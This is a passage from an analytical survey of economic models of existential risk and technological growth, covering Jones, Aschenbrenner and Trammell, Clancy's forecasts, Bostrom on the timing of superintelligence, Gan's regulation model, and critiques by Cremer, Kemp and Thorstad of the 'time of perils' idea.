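Jones also described a "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology carries some chance of killing everyone. An imaginary planner deciding for the whole society has to choose when to stop. If γ is above 1, the planner stops at some finite level of technology, because the gains keep shrinking while the possible loss does not. This result assumes that a society that stops inventing is safe.

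### Why risk might rise and then fall

Jones's main model was about individual deaths. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, adapted it to humanity as a whole. In the 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gave this formula for the hazard rate:

δₜ = δ̄ Cₜ^ε Hₜ^(−β)

Here C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods such as laboratory protection, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If C and H both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 and 0.3, it rises by about 7 per cent. There are three main possibilities:

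- **ε is smaller than β.** The hazard falls to zero as the economy grows, even if people always devote the same share of their effort to safety.
- **ε is somewhat larger than β.** A fixed share ends in disaster, but if γ is above 1, people who get richer move enough workers and scientists into safety to bring the hazard down again.
- **ε is much larger than β.** Catastrophe is certain whatever people do, because even a society that put nearly everyone to work on safety could not keep up.

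The border between the last two cases depends on how productive research is. In the model, the long-run growth rate of output per person is a fixed multiple of the population growth rate, and Aschenbrenner cites estimates of 0.5 to 2 for that multiple. People can bring the hazard down only if (ε − β) / β is smaller than the multiple. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, (ε − β) / β is about 0.33, which is below even the lowest estimate, so people can bring the hazard down.

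Aschenbrenner thought the middle case was likely, because the danger seemed to have grown over the past century even though people were probably spending a larger share of their output on safety. Part of his evidence that the danger had grown was the Doomsday Clock, which only records opinion. The third case was "surprisingly possible" too, since humanity is doomed in the model if ε is 0.75, β is slightly under 0.5 and the lowest estimate for research is used. Nobody has measured ε or β, so we cannot use the model to determine which case we are in.

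In the middle case, the hazard rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner called this the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. It would explain Sagan's time of perils in economic terms, as a period when people are rich enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

Aschenbrenner simulated this case with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today and 95 per cent of workers producing consumption goods, and found a 19.3 per cent chance of long-run survival. Population growth drives economic growth in the model. Doubling it from 1 to 2 per cent a year for 30 years raised the chance of survival to 20.8 per cent, because people became rich sooner and turned to safety sooner. But a temporary boom, with 40 years of faster population growth followed by 40 years of none, raised the accumulated hazard because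 it added danger without making people permanently richer.

After the lasting acceleration, the hazard stayed above its old path for hundreds of years before falling below it. Anyone collecting data during that time would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that this makes the prediction hard to test. A rising hazard today would be evidence neither for nor against the model, since the hazard would also be rising at this stage if growth led to certain disaster.

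### The later version

Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, used a simpler hazard function:

δₜ = δ̄ Aₜ^α xₜ^β

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they ignored safety, and x is the fraction of that amount they consume. They give up the rest by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. In the main simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption unchanged therefore halves its hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed that β is larger than α, so people can always buy more safety with the proceeds of growth. Without that assumption, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to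 nothing.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner in a poor society gives up no consumption for safety, so the annual risk of existential catastrophe rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner begins to trade consumption for safety. The effect on risk then depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow for cumulative risk to stay finite. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level. Estimates from economic behaviour mostly put γ above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner used 1.5. Those estimates come from decisions about work and investment, so applying them to the end of civilization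 is a large extrapolation.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and uses a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year for 2024. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving from 2024 onward is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology in 2024 would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Some of the numbers are illustrative, so the date of the peak is not a forecast. Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation also used a present hazard of about 0.1 per cent and a γ of 1.5, but its chance of survival was only 19.3 per cent, so the shape of the hazard curve is more informative than either percentage.

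The planner in this simulation eventually makes enormous sacrifices. In the long run, technology grows by 2 per cent a year but consumption by only 0.8 per cent, so the fraction that people consume halves about every 58 years. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates safety spending as they define it, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that people do partly for other reasons. Even so, following the planner's path would require a far greater change in priorities than any we have seen.

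Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, thought the idea of a single planner was the main problem. He argued in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that countries that had resolved conflict and understood the risks could easily combine high consumption with very low risk. Otherwise, fear of conquest can make them build dangerous weapons however rich they become. The United States, for example, was the richest country in the world when it built the hydrogen bomb.

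This objection is serious because in these models growth makes people safer largely through better policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accepted that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result. They also said their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one benefit of growth in the model is that strict regulation comes sooner.

### What happens if growth stops

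Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest argument for faster technological progress doesn't require a planner. It assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology and that civilization passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time at every level. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress doesn't make it more likely. If the hazard does fall far enough, faster progress lowers the risk of catastrophe because people spend less time in danger.

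In this model, stopping growth eventually leads to catastrophe, because the yearly hazard stays at its current level forever. Going back doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagined a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear stand-offs and biological dangers again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

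In the model with a planner, even continued growth can be fatal if it is too slow. If technology grew in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, the power would have to be greater than 5 to avoid this, given the numbers above. Technology would have to become more than 32 times as advanced each time civilization doubled in age.

This is a good argument against stopping for ever at a dangerous level, but a weak one against a short pause. Ten years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year multiplies the chance of long-run survival by 0.99, so a ten-year pause is worthwhile if people use the time to remove a danger of more than about 1 per cent.

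The argument for speed also depends on everything speeding up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^(−2), which improves over time at a rate that technology doesn't affect. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the accumulated hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the accumulated hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and trust between governments could be like this safety factor, improving no faster when technology does.

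### The danger of having a technology and the danger of inventing it

The models so far deal with state risk, which comes from having a technology and builds up over time, as the risk of nuclear war does. Transition risk, which Bostrom's urn illustrates, comes from developing something new, as when people first test a weapon or release a new organism. Faster progress reduces state risk by shortening the time at each stage, but it does not avoid transition risk, because people still have to make every invention along the way.

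Suppose civilization has to pass through a dangerous stage of technological development that takes 100 years at the ordinary pace and 50 at double the pace, and that the state hazard during this stage is 0.2 per cent a year. The inventions themselves may add a separate hazard.

| Journey | State hazard | Hazard from inventions | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years, safe inventions | 0.2 | 0 | 82% |
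| 50 years, safe inventions | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 years, risky inventions | 0.2 | 0.3 | 61% |
| 50 years, risky inventions | 0.1 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 50 years, haste makes inventions twice as risky | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50% |

On these numbers, doubling the pace still helps when the inventions are risky, unless haste raises the hazard from them by more than a third.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner modeled the effect of haste by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk at any speed, as in Jones's Russian roulette. Hurrying lowers the total risk from inventions if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. The last row of the table corresponds to a ζ of 2. ζ could exceed 1 if faster progress leaves engineers less time for tests. But one safety measure can sometimes protect against several new dangers at once, which makes speed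 less harmful. For example, monitoring a city's wastewater for unknown viruses guards against releases from every nearby laboratory.

An optimal planner who is already spending on safety responds to faster progress by spending more. In that case, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β / (γ − 1), which is always above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warned that their formula exaggerates how widely people can share safety measures, since each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

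In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They explain, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that if risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of experiments, the safest rate is finite, but it stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

The example above shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the last row's rule holds at every speed, so that multiplying the pace by m changes the state hazard to 0.2 / m and the hazard from inventions to 0.3 × m. The total hazard is lowest when m is about 0.82, or 18 per cent slower than the ordinary pace, but slowing to that pace raises the chance of survival only from 60.7 to 61.3 per cent. If the state hazard were a hundred times smaller, the safest pace would be about a twelfth of the ordinary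 one, which is still positive but which most people would call a drastic slowdown.

### Does progress bring the end forward?

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asked how valuable it would be for humanity to reach every future stage of its development one year earlier. The answer depends on what eventually ends human history. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance because of an event in space, humanity loses one year like the present and gains an extra year at its most advanced stage. If progress itself causes the end at a certain stage of technology, the end also comes a year earlier, so humanity loses a year like the present and gains nothing in return.

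If a year at the end of history is worth 100 times as much as a year now, the first case is a gain worth 99 present years and the second is a loss of one. Ord argued that we know too little about which case we are in to assume advancing progress is good for the long-run future. He thought it safer to try to change where humanity is going, for example by advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, than to change how soon it gets there.

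This is compatible with the economists' result about speed. When ζ is 1, speeding up doesn't change the probability that an invention eventually kills everyone, but if one does, it happens sooner. A society that speeds up could therefore lose years of good life without becoming more likely to destroy itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that Ord had already argued, as they do, that slowing down is a mistake if the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The disagreement about speed is mostly about which kind of danger is larger.

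### Clancy and the forecasters

Clancy wanted to know whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science, given that advances in biology may soon let more people engineer deadly viruses. His report, first published in 2023, compares science as usual with a world in which science pauses for a year. The pause delays gains in income and health, but it also delays what Clancy calls the time of perils, by which he means a jump in the yearly danger from engineered viruses. He estimated that the gains are very large. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

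For the danger, he used a 2022 forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, and half were mostly specialists in the risks. Both groups estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 0.25 per cent by 2030, 1.5 per cent by 2050 and 4 per cent by 2100. The experts' medians were 1.22, 8 and 10.25 per cent. If we treat each set of medians as the forecast of a single person in 2022, they imply these yearly chances:

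| Group | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Domain experts | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |

Both groups expected the danger to roughly double after 2030, which supports Clancy's assumption. The experts' estimates then fall to about a seventh of their peak, as if they expected the time of perils to end. But their forecasts for natural pandemics also rise and then fall, though less steeply, and engineered viruses can't explain that. Part of the pattern may come from how people answer questions about distant dates.

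Clancy found that if science creates no risk of ending civilization, its benefits outweigh its costs as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or 12 million out of eight billion. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths over 2020 and 2021, so a pause would make sense only if science killed more people every year than the pandemic did on average in those two years. Neither group of forecasters expected anything close to this.

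The possibility of extinction makes it much less clear whether faster science is desirable. Clancy estimated that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. With the experts' figures, one version of the model favours not accelerating science for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Using the superforecasters' extinction risk, with everything else unchanged, would raise that threshold to about 14,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' view. But a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so someone who values future people as much as present people could oppose faster science even on the lower forecast.

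Whether a pause prevents the danger or only postpones it matters as much as the choice of forecasters. In Clancy's example, AI develops separately from academic biology and might eventually provide a defence against engineered viruses. Delaying the biology could then let the defence arrive before the weapon. But if the defence depends on the same science, a pause delays it too, and Clancy recognizes that speeding up the science could shorten the dangerous period.

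### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones returned to the subject in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), this time asking how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone. The planner can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger.

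In Jones's model, each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until people value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. Jones starts from a value of six times, and γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, determines how quickly that value rises to ten as consumption grows.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Accepted chance of extinction |
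| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, so enough growth can compensate for almost any danger. When γ is 2 or 3, utility has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. On Jones's figures, even unlimited consumption would justify at most a 14 per cent one-off risk of extinction if γ is 2, or 8 per cent if it is 3.

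Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, so a person can reasonably risk some years to gain many more.

His answer also depends on the assumption that people are safe once they stop using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object in their 2025 version that if some risky technology already exists, stopping leaves that danger in place, while further development might have removed it.

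In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Growiec and Prettner consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such AI to take over the main decisions in the economy and think this would be irreversible. If its goals match human interests, output could eventually grow as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year. If they don't, humanity might die out, either at once or later.

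They concluded that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, even when it is low. If nobody could reduce it to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. As in Jones's table, the result depends on whether utility has a ceiling. They found that only unbounded utility could overturn it, and that even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety. Including accidents and deliberate misuse, which they ignored, would strengthen their case, but a reader who doubts that AI will take over has less reason to accept it.

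### Whose lives count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached a very different conclusion by counting only people alive now. He compared developing superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone alive today will eventually die and a superintelligence might cure ageing.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average and could expect 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If they care only about how many years they can expect to live, they should accept any chance of death below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). Bostrom's fuller models also allow for progress in safety research, impatience and the declining value of extra years. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan in many settings was to develop the capability quickly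 and then pause briefly before using it fully.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* analyses which timing is best for people alive today, so its conclusion need not be a reversal of Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk. In the online post of the paper, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimize existential risk, but set this aside because the paper was already so long. For someone who cares about future generations, extinction is a far greater loss than it is for people alive today, and saving today's people sooner is a much smaller gain.

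The mathematician Olle Häggström still found the conclusion of Bostrom's argument abhorrent under present circumstances. He observed in *full speed ahead* that he was 58 and that AI might kill everyone before he reached 65. A person of that age has more to gain from a cure for ageing than a 20-year-old, so the argument should appeal to him more than to most people.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, had already tried the calculation that Bostrom left out. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. On these estimates, delay lowers the total risk as long as all other dangers together add less than about 1 per cent a year.

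By that rule, delay is clearly safer on Ord's estimates. His estimates of the risks other than AI combine to about 9 per cent a century, or 0.09 per cent a year if spread evenly. Delay would still be safer if research were only a fifth as productive as McAleese guessed. If it were a twentieth as productive, a year of research would reduce risk by only 0.05 percentage points, and building superintelligence sooner would be slightly safer, provided that a successful superintelligence would end the other dangers.

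Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a more detailed model of an AI company around the same uncertainty. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves the hazard of each advance unchanged. A pause stops the hazard from new advances while it lasts, but existing models remain dangerous. In either case, the extra time makes people safer only if researchers use it to reduce the danger of later models.

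In Gan's numerical scenario, the company takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 per cent, which corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.39. The regulator wants to keep the hazard near 1 per cent a month without delaying any advance by more than a year, because a rival might catch up.

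To meet the first goal, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which takes almost six halvings. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months, and the company has at most 30. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

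The company in Gan's model can do its safety research first and then develop its AI models on the original schedule. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts development a year late, it can match the full-speed pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. In one such plan the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even at the lowest productivity for which the plan delivers both promised results. These numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

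## Since 2021: The charge that existential-risk thinkers still believe in progress

Humanity can have a long future only if the danger eventually falls, and most people who study existential risk hope that it will. Some critics think this hope is the old belief in progress in another form. Verdoux had said much the same about transhumanists in 2009, but the best-known version came from two researchers who worked on existential risk themselves, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they thought had dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers. In their account it combines three beliefs:

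- Transhumanism, here the view that a technologically advanced future could contain far better lives than ours, probably posthuman ones.
- Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total well-being in them, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

Together these beliefs imply that the future is enormously valuable. Bostrom estimated that computers built throughout our supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10³⁸ people per century. If those lives count as much as ours, losing them would be far worse than losing the eight billion people alive today.

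Cremer and Kemp argued that few people share this outlook. They cited a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that an unpopular view can still be true, but they worried that a small group was deciding for everyone else which futures count as disasters.

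### When standing still counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp found a belief in progress in the definition of existential risk itself. Bostrom's 2013 list of the ways humanity could fail included never reaching "technological maturity", by which he meant the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". Cremer and Kemp pointed out that if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without any major new technology, this would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that soon killed everybody.

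*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), makes a similar complaint. Schuster and Woods argue that Bostrom's definition turns a posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation, because it counts anything less as a failure. They also see a resemblance to the Christian story of redemption, as Carl Becker had in the Enlightenment's faith in progress.

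By Bostrom's definition, as in his 2002 paper, giving up technology can't save humanity. If a permanent halt would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, someone who counts only extinction would see a large improvement, but Bostrom's definition would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 100 per cent. That conclusion follows from the definition, without any evidence about the halt.

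But Bostrom could define failure this way without predicting success, just as a doctor can regard death before 80 as premature without predicting that her patients will live that long. He thought the chance of existential catastrophe was at least 25 per cent. His definition commits him to the view that more power could make life much better, but not to the safer-by-default assumption, which he had attacked for years.

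People who aren't utilitarians or transhumanists could also see permanent stagnation as a serious loss. If nobody could ever find another cure, each later generation would suffer from the remaining diseases without having chosen to. Someone who cares about justice could object to that as strongly as a utilitarian. The objection depends on what people are stuck with, so it is much weaker against the peaceful billion years that Cremer and Kemp describe.

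Ord tried to avoid the problem by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's "potential", which he left open. He wanted humanity to first make itself safe and then spend a long time discussing what future it wants, which he called the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp replied that humanity can't protect its potential before deciding what that potential is. They also noticed that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on space travel and transhumanism.

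This reply is only partly right. Almost everyone can agree that an asteroid strike would destroy plenty of good options, as Cremer and Kemp concede. That agreement is enough to start work on asteroids, but not to decide whether humanity should accept some risk of extinction to become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp proposed studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of which societies are worth having, which would at least make clear when a writer is relying on a particular view of the good.

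### Do they think technology is unstoppable?

Cremer and Kemp also accused the field of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and people can do little to change it. They found it strange that researchers blamed new technologies for most of the risk but rarely asked how to stop any of them. Their example was *The Precipice*, which names AI as the greatest danger and accepts that delay could help, yet recommends safety research on advanced AI rather than a moratorium.

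Cremer and Kemp described several reasons people give for not trying to stop technological development. Bostrom conjectured that people will obtain every important capability unless research effectively ceases. Others think military and economic competition will force states to build anything that gives them a large advantage. Many effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good, think controlling technology is too hard to be worth the effort. In the revised version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that in each case researchers end up not considering the option of stopping.

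They reply with two historical examples. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed such research. Early factory owners chose steam engines over more reliable and efficient water mills because steam let them build in cities full of poor workers. The steam example shows that people don't always adopt the better machine. The weather example is less persuasive because rainmaking has never won a war, and the argument from competition applies only to technologies that give a large advantage.

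Determinism is also different from belief in progress. Von Neumann thought nobody could stop technology, and it frightened him. By 2025, some of the field's most prominent members were not determinists. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments should agree to stop the development of superintelligence, which assumes that people can choose not to build it.

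### Which researchers the charge fits

Beard and Torres divide existential-risk research up to 2020 into three waves, and the charge fits some of them much better than others. The first wave grew out of transhumanism and total utilitarianism in the early 2000s. It includes Bostrom's 2002 paper, which closely fits Cremer and Kemp's description.

The second wave came with effective altruism after 2009. Its members had no prior commitment to transhumanism, but most still wanted to maximize the value of the future. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Their definition did not mention technological maturity. Some effective altruists worried most about futures with astronomical suffering. They thought an advanced civilization that spread through space could be worse than extinction,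 a view far removed from Condorcet's faith in progress.

The third wave brought in people from disaster studies, earth science and public policy, who are less interested in utopia than in why societies are vulnerable. Karin Kuhlemann complained that researchers prefer "sexy" risks such as rogue AI, which are sudden and make humans look ingenious, to "unsexy" ones such as the loss of topsoil. Rees co-wrote one of this wave's main papers, a 2018 classification of catastrophes by which systems fail and how the damage spreads. It would be odd to accuse these researchers of too much faith in technology. Beard and Torres add that the waves overlap and that many scholars have worked in more than one.

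Torres was one of those scholars, and had once defined an existential risk as anything that permanently stops people from exploiting much of the usable energy in the universe. By 2021 Torres had turned against the outlook, and wrote in an essay for *Aeon* that longtermism was quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. Torres feared that if the stakes are astronomical, people could justify almost any harm that seems to improve humanity's chances. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics.

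The history helps us understand where the ideas came from, but not whether they are true. The acronym also obscures an important disagreement, because it covers both Kurzweil, who welcomed superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants to ban it.

Torres made a better argument about technology. Longtermists often say that people will need advanced technology to survive, because the sun will make the earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Torres answered that technology is far more likely to destroy humanity long before then. This is a strong reason to be patient about developing technology, but it doesn't justify stopping for ever, since people would still have to leave or protect the earth within the billion years.

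### The time of perils

The best evidence for the charge is the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan imagined that many planetary civilizations discover science and suddenly acquire immense powers. Some set limits on what they may do and pass safely through the time of perils, while the others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history" and thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely for a few centuries.

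Ord adopted the idea, and his estimates show how much it assumes. He guessed that humanity had about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe for the rest of its history. He put the risk this century at one in six, which leaves a 5/6 chance of surviving it, so the chance of then surviving every later century must be 0.5 / (5/6), or 60 per cent. Ord therefore thought that if humanity gets through this century, it will probably be safe from then on.

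People who fear existential risk say it is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should keep rising. Expecting the risk to fall therefore looks inconsistent at first, and they need some reason to think the trend will reverse.

The philosopher David Thorstad showed in *High risk, low reward* (2023) how much depends on that reversal. He started with a simple model that Ord had used. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

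v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only 4v, as much as four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose someone removes this century's risk entirely but can't affect later ones. Humanity is certain to enjoy this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total rises by v, from 4v to 5v. The gain is the same for any other value of r, because a lower risk makes the future more valuable but also leaves less danger to remove, and the two effects cancel exactly.

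In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent, although most people expect reducing risk to be more valuable when the danger is greater. Cutting the risk in every future century by 90 per cent, from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, raises the value of the future from 4v to 49v. That is a large gain, but nowhere near the scale of the 10³⁸ people per century that Bostrom had in mind.

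The stakes become astronomical only if a safe period follows the perilous one. The table gives Thorstad's results for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. The column headings give the length of the perilous period in centuries, and the row labels give the risk per century after it ends.

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
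| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The perilous period has to be short and the later period very safe. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 1 per cent chance of reaching safety, so surviving the first century makes little difference.

Thorstad's result is a problem for the claim that existential risk matters incomparably more than poverty or disease, but it doesn't show that work on existential risk is a waste of time. Even with no safe period, the action in the table is worth 0.1v, equivalent to ten years of life for everyone on earth. A person could support it for the sake of people now alive and their grandchildren, without any view about the next million years.

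### What is supposed to make the danger fall

Sagan and Ord hoped that wisdom would catch up with power. Ord compared humanity to an adolescent and hoped it would acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad complained that neither explained why this should happen or how it would reduce risk so steeply. He then tried to estimate the effect of unity. Some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so a single world government would have at most twenty times as many people to care about as they do. It might therefore take existential risk twenty times as seriously, but the risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

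This calculation leaves out the main benefit of unity. A government with no rivals has nobody to race against, so it could end an arms race even if it cared no more about the future than governments do now. The better objection is that nobody knows how to create such a government, or how to stop it from becoming a tyranny.

Protective technology could also bring the hazard down. In Aschenbrenner's first model, rich societies buy enough safety to do this. Thorstad objected that the danger in that model comes from consumption, whereas engineered viruses and AI are dangerous because of the technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model largely meets this objection, since its hazard depends on the level of technology, but it still assumes a wise planner and safety measures that work well enough. In the forum discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter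 suspected that Aschenbrenner's original conclusion rests mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. If so, the model shows what would follow if safety research worked that well, but gives little reason to expect that it will.

Some protective technologies also create dangers. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the earth can also push one towards it. Ord therefore thinks research on deflection may be a bad idea, since large asteroids rarely threaten the earth but people would have military and commercial uses for the machine.

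Space settlement could reduce the risk by spreading people out. If each of ten settlements has a 20 per cent chance of destruction in a century, and they fail independently, the chance of losing them all is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But a hostile AI or a war between settlements could reach all of them. If such a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each century, the total risk can't fall below 1 per cent, however many settlements people build. The action is then worth only 1.6v, according to the table, even after a short time of perils. Torres has argued that expansion into space would itself cause catastrophic conflicts.

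Thorstad set aside one further possibility, that a superintelligent AI might take charge and manage all the other risks. This is a large omission, because many people who now work on AI see that possibility as the main reason to expect the danger to end, and because a single invention could produce the sudden drop in risk that better institutions probably can't.

Defenders can also reply that their argument doesn't require confidence in the time of perils. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is one in a million per century, the action in the table is worth about 16,000v. Even a 1 per cent chance that this is right makes the action worth about 160v. This is a good reply to Thorstad if the probability is 1 per cent. If it were one in a trillion, the reply would resemble what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises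 an enormous number of happy days in exchange for your wallet. You should refuse even though you can't be certain he is lying.

Constant risk is also a strong assumption. In another forum discussion, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a commenter who works on such models agrees that the risk is unlikely to stay constant for long periods and wants to study versions in which it falls. If the risk started at 20 per cent per century and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely, but if it doubled every century, humanity would be gone within a few centuries. Nobody has good evidence about which of these is closer to the truth.

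The charge is partly right about the time of perils. Anyone who says that humanity will *probably* become safe if it survives this century is predicting a kind of progress, and the arguments for that prediction are weak. But someone who acts on a 1 per cent chance of lasting safety hardly believes in progress. Sagan and Ord also expect danger unless people act, rather than safety by default. Sagan's civilizations survive only if they set limits, and Ord thinks humanity has to grow wiser.

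### Becker, Ćirković and Ball

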